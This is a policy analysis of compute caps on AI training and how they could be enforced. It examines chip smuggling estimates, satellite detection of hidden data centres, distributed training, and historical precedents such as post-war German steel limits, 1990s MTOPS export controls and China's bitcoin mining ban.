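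Evidence from inside the companies suggests otherwise. In a July note on the research with Cunningham, METR (2026) said that the evidence for any particular bottleneck, including compute, was not overwhelming. Its November study of Anthropic found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks before publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports McCandlish's explanation that revealing what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster. Even the full analysis might not settle what a cap would do, because Anthropic's compute was almost certainly growing during the study, and a shortage of experiments would show up mainly in a company whose compute had stopped growing.

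### Lowering the cap, limiting research or measuring capability

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), an early treaty proposal, would lower its compute threshold over time as methods improve, as would Al Ramiah and colleagues. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives a reason to think this could work. A developer cannot simply choose to train an equally capable model with less compute, so the cap weakens only as fast as methods improve. Regulators could track those improvements and lower the cap regularly.

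Each time regulators lower the compute threshold, the rules cover smaller clusters. One H100 running all year at peak speed performs about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today will be within that chip's reach in about four and a half years. At 2.5-fold a year, it would take almost nine years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors must either monitor a large amount of compute from the start or expand their coverage over time. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that compute limits will become unworkable at some point if progress continues, for example if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Long before then, regulators would be inspecting universities and small companies, and banning training runs that had been legal a year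 earlier.

Limits on research would slow improvements in how efficiently developers use compute. Barnett describes a budget of 10^21 FLOP a month for each researcher or developer, which one H100 at peak speed would use up in 12 days. Chips could count their own operations to enforce it. Such a budget would restrict scientists who have no interest in building powerful AI, and it would not stop innovations that need almost no FLOP. Barnett therefore wants legal limits on research alongside compute caps, as in MIRI's draft treaty, and accepts that they would delay AI's benefits as well as its risks. Governments would have to judge what researchers are working on, which is more intrusive than counting chips and easier to get wrong.

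Regulators could instead limit capability directly, using a score like the one Ho and colleagues devised. The score would reflect gains from better methods, reinforcement learning and distillation, because it measures the finished model. It would also depend on how much inference the testers allowed, so the rules would have to fix that amount. But a score, unlike a FLOP count, is available only after training, when someone could already steal or misuse the model. Models with the same score can also have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall scores predicted on a programming test and worse on one that involved images.

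The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro 154 points, with a margin of error from 151.5 to 158.4. That range is as wide as the gap between OpenAI's o1 and o3 on Anthropic's version of the index. If the limit were 155, regulators could not tell from the score whether the model had exceeded it. They could use compute to choose which training runs to examine, then use test scores to decide which models to restrict, but they might miss a small run with an unusually good method.

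## Undeclared capacity and chip smuggling

A developer can use better methods to do more within a cap, or break the cap by using chips the authorities don't know about. Whether breaking it is worthwhile depends on how big the hidden site must be, how valuable its output is, how many inspectors are looking, and how severely the law punishes violators.

Suppose cheating brings a gain *G* if it succeeds and a penalty *F* if it fails, and let *p* be the chance of punishment. Cheating is profitable on average if (1 − *p*)*G* is larger than *pF*, so the authorities have to raise *p* above *G* ÷ (*G* + *F*) to deter it. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives figures for a rough example. Three reported cases of AI chip smuggling probably earned about $140 million in profit, an average of $47 million each, and the penalties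 per case could exceed $200 million. Smugglers would then have to expect at least a 19% chance of punishment to be deterred.

According to CNAS, past smuggling of American technology to China has rarely led to any penalty. The profits from the three cases were more than double the enforcement budget of BIS, the agency responsible for export controls, which was roughly $55 million a year.

Smugglers usually have to keep trading to make money, so investigators who catch one can trace earlier shipments and stop later ones. A developer secretly training a forbidden model may only need to succeed once. At peak speed, 1,000 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, so if inspectors took a month to find the site, someone could already have copied the model elsewhere.

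### China's ban on bitcoin mining

No country has outlawed large AI training runs, but in June 2021 China banned another use of computing power, bitcoin mining. In bitcoin mining, computers around the world race to guess the answer to a numerical puzzle, and the winner earns new bitcoins. Miners measure their speed, or hashrate, in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses.

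The best-known estimates of miners' locations come from Cambridge University. Most miners join a pool, which combines its members' guesses and shares the winnings. A few pools used their members' internet addresses to total their mining by country, and sent Cambridge the results. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, these pools covered 32% to 38% of the world's mining, and the researchers assumed that the rest was distributed the same way. The table adds later estimates from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor.

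| Period | Estimate by | China's share of world bitcoin mining |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Cambridge | 75.5% |
| April 2021 | Cambridge | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | Cambridge | 0% |
| September 2021 | Cambridge | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | Cambridge | 21.1% |
| Last quarter of 2025 | Hashrate Index | 14.1% |
| June 2026 | Hashrate Index | 12.2% |

China's share was falling well before the ban, as the April figure in *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) showed. The ban had an immediate effect. The same paper reported that the world's total hashrate dropped by 38% in June and that declared mining in China fell to zero.

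In *Bitcoin mining* (2022), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that mining in China stopped in the summer of 2021 and then returned in September at more than a fifth of the world total. Nobody could have found or built that many hidden sites in a month. More likely, many miners kept working through the summer and disguised their location until they felt safer. Cambridge's August figures also showed more than 4% of world mining in each of Germany and Ireland, where its researchers knew of hardly any.

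The drop in the world total is better evidence, because analysts can estimate that total from how quickly the network solves its puzzles, without knowing where the miners are. A fall of 38% means that most Chinese miners switched off in June. The fall was smaller than China's 46% share in April, so a minority may have kept going. Cambridge may also have overstated China's share before the ban, because the pools in its sample had mostly been based there.

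Many of the machines moved abroad. Chinese miners were used to moving equipment, since they had shifted it every year from coal-powered Xinjiang to Sichuan for cheap hydropower in the rainy season. The world's hashrate fell to 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021 and was back to 194 EH/s by 21 December. By January 2022 the United States had 37.8% of it, up from 16.8% in April 2021. The ban greatly reduced mining in China, but its effect on the world total had almost disappeared within six months.

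The Cambridge series in the table stops in January 2022. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China third in the world in late 2025, behind the United States and Russia, with about 145 EH/s. Hashrate Index combines pool data with data on sales of mining machines and the use of their built-in software (*Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, 2026), so its percentages are not directly comparable with Cambridge's. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) reports that most people in the industry already accepted that mining had never entirely left China.

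Even so, miners in China had nearly as much computing power in late 2025, despite the ban, as miners in the whole world had in January 2021, before it. Cambridge's figures imply that the global total then was about 149 EH/s. The miners in China needed far fewer machines to reach that level because newer ones are faster, so a cap on operations would have been much harder to maintain than a cap on the number of machines.

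Enforcement still seems to matter. In *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, Philpot (2026) estimates that Chinese mining fell to 115 EH/s by June 2026, 8% less than a year earlier, while American and Russian mining grew. He attributes the decline to a crackdown in Xinjiang. Bitcoin also lost about half its value after October 2025, which made mining less profitable everywhere, but that does not explain why China did worse than its two largest rivals.

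Hashrate Index describes some Chinese operations as "semi-tolerated", so local officials may know about part of the surviving capacity and leave it alone. Venezuela is a more extreme case. Its government reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, yet mining there rose by about a fifth in one quarter. Philpot reports that the state runs most of the mining there. An AI treaty could face a similar problem if the government responsible for inspections also owned the hidden site.

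In other respects, cryptocurrency mining is easier to hide than training. Each mining machine works independently, so an owner can spread a thousand machines across ten buildings with almost no loss of output. Chips training a model normally have to exchange results constantly, so developers put them in one place. Miners could also move to countries where mining was legal, which AI developers could not do under a worldwide cap.

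### How many AI chips reach China illegally

American export controls have restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese developers have good reason to want them. CNAS counted 22 notable models developed only in China whose training hardware was public, and just two were trained on Chinese chips. Selling the restricted chips is legal within China, so American officials can act only against the part of the trade outside China.

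CNAS estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. As a rough check, it searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. It warned that the sellers' figures were patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legal supply chains, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scales it up for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by what each sells in a year. For 2024, it assumes roughly 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between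 204 and 12,000 chips. The methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, and the combined estimate is 660,000.

The table shows the estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets. ChinaTalk's analyst projected forward from the CNAS figure for 2024.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | Not covered | Not covered |
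| ChinaTalk | Taken from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI also took most of its assumptions about sellers from CNAS. The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters notice between 10% and 80% of smuggling, most likely about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 130,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the total would be about 160,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 1.3 million at 10%.

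Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the chips in Epoch AI's list of diversions. In one, the US Department of Justice indicted several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, for allegedly diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a company that was sending them on to China. The indictment gives a value only for the servers that arrived in April and May 2025, $510 million, but it alleges that most of the others went there too. In the second case, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000 as possibly smuggled and allows that none of them may have reached China.

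Most of these allegations have not been proved in court. The cases that have gone further are much smaller. In one, a plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. Singaporean authorities arrested three people in early 2025 over servers worth $390 million.

Newer evidence comes from trade records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per unit of computing power in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Trade records can disagree for reasons other than smuggling, and since Megaspeed's data centres are in Malaysia, Epoch AI may have already counted some of these chips.

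How much chip smuggling matters depends on what the limit is for. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips is about 3% of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's. An American government trying to keep a lead might accept smuggling on that scale, since the United States would still have far more chips. But it would undermine a treaty banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP, because 1% of the smuggled chips, working together at peak speed, would reach that ceiling in less than two days.

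Smuggling also depends on how much buyers will pay above the legal price. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that a January 2026 rule change could allow legal exports of up to a million chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. That should make smuggling those chips less profitable, but it doesn't help buyers who want the faster B200.

### Proposals to keep track of chips

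CNAS wants companies to notify BIS whenever a controlled chip crosses a border or changes owner. Chip designers would add software that lets owners prove their chips are not in China, and BIS could require regular proof as a condition of export licences. Officials would then learn which chips had gone missing and who had sold them. CNAS also supported raising BIS's total budget from $191 million to $313 million, arguing that larger fines would probably pay for the increase.

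Its other main proposal is to pay informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. It has paid out $2.2 billion since 2011, which implies penalties of $7 billion to $22 billion. Chip smuggling seems well suited to such rewards, since a large shipment involves many people and the penalties would be high.

Remote location checks depend on the chip being secure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that anyone who extracted the secret key a chip uses to sign its replies could fake its location. The alternative is to send inspectors to count the chips and install cameras that would show if any were removed. Governments could start doing this now, but only at sites whose owners let inspectors in.

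### How small a site inspectors could find

Chips that are already untracked are harder to deal with. Epoch AI has not traced 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten divide these into about 1.1 million in China and 3.4 million that belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners. They expect that researchers could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. A million H100s could reach 10^27 FLOP, the highest ceiling anyone has proposed, in 12 days, but Koopmanschap and Barten think even 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

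The count is not accurate to within a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records an April 2026 correction of an error that had inflated the figure for "other" owners, and the world total, by about that much. Knowing who owns the chips also does not show where they are. Epoch AI has identified sites housing only 15% of them, though it looked only for very large sites.

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect those above about 10 megawatts, the power used by some 10,000 H100s. Their heat requires large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive features.

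The next table compares these sizes with the proposed ceilings, assuming a cheat would run the chips at peak speed for 116 days.

| Ceiling on a training run | H100s needed to reach it | Power | Visibility from above if nobody hides the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Clear |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Clear, but near the limit |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Hard to tell from ordinary buildings |
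| 10^24 FLOP | 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive |

Satellites could therefore help enforce a ceiling no lower than about 10^26, and MIRI's ceiling is a hundred times lower. A violator who wanted to finish sooner would need more chips and be easier to spot.

Electricity records have the same weakness. Researchers estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of American businesses use about as much power as 100 H100s. Even a steady 10-megawatt load could belong to a factory or a bitcoin mine, and the United States has at least 137 large mining sites.

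The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study by an outside researcher, whose software found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Four misses are not enough to fix a lower limit. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do much better, but their figures assume that the owner is not trying to hide the data centre. If the owner is, they think inspectors could not rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

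As a cap falls, finding hidden sites gets harder faster than the rest of enforcement does. Inspectors who know where a chip is can monitor it, or cut its power if they have doubts, whether the ceiling is 10^27 or 10^24. Tracking new chips doesn't get much harder either, because it depends on a handful of factories. But with a lower ceiling, smaller sites can break the cap. These look more like other buildings, so inspectors have many more buildings to check, and they employ fewer people who might talk. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, regulators trying to hold capability steady would have to lower the cap from the second row of the table to the last in about two and a half years.

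If new chips were strictly tracked, inspectors would need to find only the hidden chips that existed when the agreement began, and those would gradually break down or fall behind newer ones. About a million chips are unaccounted for today, which is a strong reason to start tracking well before anyone signs a cap.

### Training across several sites

A developer might avoid building a large site by distributing training across several smaller ones. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites merge their results, so the links between sites can be much slower than those within a site.

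*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. Twenty such sites, with 100,000 H100s in total, could reach 10^27 FLOP in 116 days at peak speed, though waiting for one another would slow them down. Each site would use about 5 megawatts, half the power at which satellites can reliably detect a site, and would have half the computing speed that Miotti's 2025 plan allows a single cluster.

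Without a ban, companies will probably keep using a few large sites, which are simpler to run. Anyone planning to break a ban would have a reason to spread their chips across more sites, so the report recommends monitoring even fairly small data centres and tracking chips in preference to searching for buildings. MIRI's rule that chips working on the same job count as one cluster helps only at sites that inspectors know about.

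At known sites, inspectors could still block training by limiting connection speeds. The report suggests groups of 128 chips with fast internal links and very slow links to everything else. As distributed training improves, inspectors would have to slow the outside links further, which could eventually interfere with ordinary service.

Spreading undeclared chips across more sites usually takes more staff, which makes a leak more likely. Baker and colleagues say that the success of whistleblower programmes depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. If each person had a 1% chance of reporting the project, independently of the others, a team of 50 would keep the secret about 60% of the time and a team of 200 only about 13%. Real staff do not decide independently, and a government could pick people it trusts and threaten the rest, so informants would probably work better against companies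 than against states.

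## Why governments raise or abandon caps

Caps can end through cheating, but governments also raise or drop them, sometimes while nearly everyone is complying. A cap immediately hurts people who know exactly what they have lost, while its benefit is a harm that doesn't happen. Producers not covered by the cap carry on as before. Technology improves until ordinary machines reach the limit. Governments also find new enemies, and may start to want the output they once feared.

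A government can plan from the start to review a cap's level while keeping its aim, so raising a cap does not always mean that it failed. Most proposals for a compute cap include such a review. A cap fails when a party withdraws or when nobody pursues the aim any longer.

### German steel, 1946 to 1952

In March 1946 the four powers occupying Germany limited its steel production to 5.8 million tonnes a year, about a quarter of its 1938 output. They reasoned that a Germany short of steel could not rearm. Britain, whose zone contained the Ruhr steelworks, had argued for a higher figure and the Soviet Union for a lower one.

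At first the ceiling had almost no effect, because shortages of coal, transport and food for workers kept steel output to about 3 million tonnes in 1947. But the plan also determined which factories the Allies would dismantle, and it limited the exports Germany would need to pay for its food. Britain and the United States were spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on supplies for their zones, and Germany's neighbours needed its goods for their own recovery. In August 1947 Britain and the United States raised the limit to 10.7 million tonnes for their combined zones alone. They had little reason to protect the joint plan, because cooperation with the Soviet Union had largely broken down.

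France objected because it feared a German revival and wanted Ruhr coal for its own steelworks. To reassure France, the Western governments set up an international authority in 1949 to oversee how the Ruhr's coal and steel were shared out. West Germany's steel limit was then 11.1 million tonnes, and its steelworks exceeded it in 1950, when the Korean War drove up demand. The Western Allies wanted West German help with their defence, so they agreed to allow extra steel for that purpose. In 1951 France, West Germany and four other countries signed a treaty placing their coal and steel under a common authority, and by 1952 the limit was gone.

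In 1947 the Allies raised the cap on German steel but kept the principle that they should limit it. After 1950 they gave up that principle because they wanted the capacity that the cap had been written to prevent. France could accept this partly because shared control of the industry gave it another safeguard.

### Supercomputers and the MTOPS limit

The nearest precedent for a FLOP limit is an American export control. In the 1990s the US government rated computers in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) and required a licence to export machines above a certain rating to countries it distrusted. Officials used this hardware rating as a proxy for the risk that a computer would help with nuclear weapons, codebreaking or military operations.

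The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Export Controls* (2002) that presidents revised the control threshold seven times between 1993 and January 2002, raising it nearly a thousandfold. The first change, by the Bureau of Export Administration (1994), increased the definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers, with China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia in the third. The table shows the limits above which exporters to that tier needed a licence. Its figures come from GAO, Federal Register rules (1999) and the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002).

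| Revision | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| Early 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in about two and a half years, and the separate military limit disappeared along the way.

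Officials mostly attributed the increases to market conditions. Before the 1996 revision they relied on a Stanford University study. According to GAO's summary, it found that controlling machines below 7,000 MTOPS would cost too much, become less and less effective, and damage the credibility of export controls. The Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) defended 28,000 MTOPS as "a realistic and enforceable control level" because computers up to that speed were widely on sale. Three months later the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) tripled the limit, citing rapid technological advances.

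Technology had overtaken the older limits. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), put most new desktop computers of 2004 at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. An ordinary office machine was therefore 30 to 60 times faster than the supercomputer of 1993 and would have needed a licence under the 1996 limit for military buyers.

The last increase is harder to justify. The revision began with a letter from a coalition of computer exporters. The president's report to Congress predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors, rated at nearly 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available by early 2002. GAO contacted the ten companies that the report named as makers of such servers and found that only one, Unisys, was building them. Some others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to. Defense Department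 officials told GAO that the forecast came from industry representatives, who had said the market was about to be flooded and that foreign firms would capture it if the limit stayed. The Commerce Department did not formally study foreign supply because, its officials said, industry had already made its case informally.

A 1998 law was supposed to prevent this by requiring that, before raising the limit, the president report on whether foreign suppliers offered such machines, what military uses they had, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO found that the report of December 2001 covered only availability, and covered it poorly. GAO had noted in 1998 that, except for nuclear weapons, officials had not worked out how particular countries might use faster computers for military purposes, or at what speeds. In 2000 it complained that the government had still not clearly said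 which security interests the limits protected, which left availability as the only question officials could answer.

Officials disagreed about whether any limit could work. The State Department told GAO that control was no longer effective because countries could link smaller computers together to get the same power. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that such a cluster could not match a single high-performance machine. State Department officials also worried that other agreements might be harder to reach because the United States had raised the limit without the agreement of the 33 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the forum that coordinates such controls.

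In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the licensing and notification requirements. The general control level nevertheless rose from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS that December, according to the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a measure that gave more weight to specially built supercomputers. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS had rated these machines similarly to clusters of cheap, widely sold processors, although the supercomputers mattered far more to national security.

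Though flawed, this was a revision and not a collapse, since the government kept controlling the fastest computers and eventually found a better way to identify them. The government wanted to stay ahead of rivals, so a limit that rose with the technology made some sense. A ceiling on training compute would instead aim to keep anyone from building a dangerous system, and it would face pressure to move both up and down. As chips get faster, more owners will be able to reach the ceiling, and regulators will be tempted to raise it to a level they can police, while better training methods give them a reason to lower it. The computer industry's experience suggests that the companies asking for a higher ceiling would supply much of the evidence.

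### Pauses on new data centres

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019. The island has little land and few sources of renewable power, and by 2020 data centres used about 7% of its electricity. In January 2022 the government ended the pause, and that July it invited companies to bid for about 60 megawatts of new capacity, enough for some 60,000 H100s. Bidders had to show that their sites would use no more than 1.3 times as much power in total as the computers consumed. The government awarded about 80 megawatts to four operators in 2023, and in 2024 it promised at least 300 more.

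Singapore's officials could check whether the pause served its purpose, and they replaced it with conditions that served the same purpose. They could also see its drawback, as developers turned to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. Johor's data-centre capacity grew from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to more than a gigawatt three years later, counting sites planned or under construction. A local pause can relocate computing power without reducing the total.

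Other places have also moved from bans to conditions. Amsterdam and a neighbouring municipality halted new data centres in July 2019 and a year later replaced the halt with limits on their location and power use. In Ireland, where data centres used more than a fifth of metered electricity by 2023, the grid operator in effect stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. At the end of 2025 the energy regulator began allowing them again if operators provide their own generation. The American ballot measures of November 2026 are too recent to judge, but a company that solved the problems with electricity and water could remove much of the reason for them. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. This disclosure would help anyone trying to enforce a compute cap, though it would not itself limit compute.

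### American chip limits for China

The United States has both tightened and loosened its limits on AI chips for China. The first rules, issued in October 2022, restricted chips by their speed and by how fast they could exchange data. Nvidia soon sold China versions with slower links, and the government closed that loophole a year later. In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to limit access worldwide with the AI Diffusion Rule. Nvidia called it "unprecedented and misguided" and warned that it would squander America's advantage, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). In May, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

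The new administration then repeatedly changed its own limits. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. It agreed to allow them again in July, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue. The licensing policy of January 2026 made it possible to license much faster chips, and approvals for nearly 900,000 advanced chips followed.

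In November 2026 the government tightened the limits again by restricting the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that such rentals could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. The rule also covers chips already outside the United States. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre that starts renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers will need authorisation, even if it bought its chips for something else. Companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now generally need licences for advanced chips as well.

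A scandal had made the old policy embarrassing. Days earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company suspected of diverting chips. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the Commerce Department was late to act against Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. In an unusual step, the Commerce Department's export bureau said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The rule came out on the day Trump left for another meeting with Xi Jinping.

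The broad aim of keeping the best chips from China survived these changes, but the level of the cap moved with trade talks, company lobbying and bad publicity, and no published test determined when it should rise or fall. The new limit on rented computing may also become outdated quickly, because its threshold equals about 750 H100s but fewer than 400 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. Unless officials raise it, smaller and smaller data centres will need licences, and exporters will have the same complaint that computer makers had in the 1990s.

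### The Iran nuclear deal

A cap can also end because one party leaves while the other is complying. In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below weapons grade, and to hold no more than 300 kilograms of it, in return for relief from sanctions. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored sanctions, objecting among other things that the limits would eventually expire. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then exceeded both in July 2019. By April 2021 it was enriching to 60%.

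Inspections showed whether Iran was cheating, but they could not stop an American government that thought the deal was bad from leaving it. Once the sanctions returned, Iran was limiting its nuclear program without receiving what it had been promised.

### The argument about China

Trump rejected a slowdown in AI before anyone had agreed on a cap. Amodei published his call to slow down on 12 September 2026, and Elon Musk and Altman agreed with him the same day. On 13 September Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and had to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that an emergency attempt by Congress to regulate AI would lose the race to China. David Sacks told the companies to slow down by themselves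 if their unreleased models were so frightening, and suggested that they wanted to avoid lawsuits over cyberattacks.

Two weeks later, after a summit with Xi, Trump repeated that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to the Al Jazeera report reprinted as *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he compared fears about AI to fears of climate change, which he calls a hoax, and joked that everyone was supposed to be dead by now. Any precaution against a rare disaster is open to this joke, because if nothing has happened yet, the danger may have been imaginary or may still be coming.

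Trump also opposed working with China on the technology because he thinks the side in the lead has no reason to open up to others. On 29 September he announced the White House accord, which six technology executives signed. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists its four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team to test them, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The summit did have a smaller result, White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a note to his November essay.

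The claim that a slowdown would hand the lead to China is partly a question of speed. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a paper by an economist at Texas A&M University, models it. Capability runs from 0, where AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. If *F* is the leader's capability and *F*_B the follower's, then:

follower's monthly progress = its own research + *δ*(*F* − *F*_B)

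The last term covers what the follower picks up from the leader, such as published methods and leaked ideas. Gan sets *δ* at about 0.106, so the follower absorbs roughly a tenth of the gap each month. For a follower six months behind, the gap starts at 0.058. Borrowing adds about 0.0062 a month and the follower's own research adds 0.0014, so 81% of its initial progress comes from the leader. It would take 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped completely. Its starting pace would close the gap in under eight, but there is less to borrow as the gap shrinks. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months.

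On these figures, China would catch up about a year into a complete American halt, and a slowdown could last longer. These estimates depend heavily on how much Chinese progress is borrowed. Gan derived that share from the AI Futures Project's assumed lag and catch-up time rather than measuring it. *America First*, by mtslive, makes a related argument that the United States could slow down alone because only American companies can build a frontier model.

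Gan's model also partly supports the other side. If China keeps racing, an American waiting period before new models may do research, or a ceiling on monthly risk, lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the chance of one for the world as a whole. Both rules delay the leader most at the end of the period, which lets the follower catch up when models are already powerful. Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research spread the delay over the whole period. Waiting periods were attractive because they slow development most when it is most dangerous, but this is a drawback if a rival doesn't wait.

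The AI Futures Project proposes that America start with the strictest risk limit it could sustain alone, tighten the limit if China adopts similar rules, and loosen it if China speeds up. Such a rule would make changes in the cap predictable, though it would require reliable information about Chinese laboratories.

China regulates AI more than the argument implies. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes its AI regulations as the most extensive and detailed in the world, with mandatory registration and testing of models, and finds that they did not dramatically slow innovation. The regulations show that Beijing can control its AI companies, but not that it would accept a limit on capability. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that on the weekend Trump rejected a slowdown, Xi was offering developing countries a China-led network for open-source AI.

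The American position also contains a tension. The administration cited rivalry with China as a reason not to slow down, but in the preceding year it had approved those hundreds of thousands of advanced chips for Chinese companies. Amodei, who takes the rivalry seriously, wants the opposite combination of strict chip controls to widen the American lead and slower development at home, which would use up that lead.

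### How long a joint limit could hold

If both countries agreed to stop, each would need to be sure it could catch the other cheating in time to respond. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors inside laboratories and data centres could already make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. That is convincing for sites the inspectors know about, but roughly a million chips may be at sites they don't know about.

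Gan calculates how long such an agreement would remain worth keeping. Companies keep buying chips during the pause, and in the model their compute doubles every six months, so a country that cheats later needs less time to reach the other's frozen level. A follower would need 12 months at the start of the pause, which leaves the leader plenty of time to notice and restart, but only 5.7 months after two years. As the warning gets shorter, each side has to pay for more monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, the cost exceeds the benefit once the warning falls below about 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

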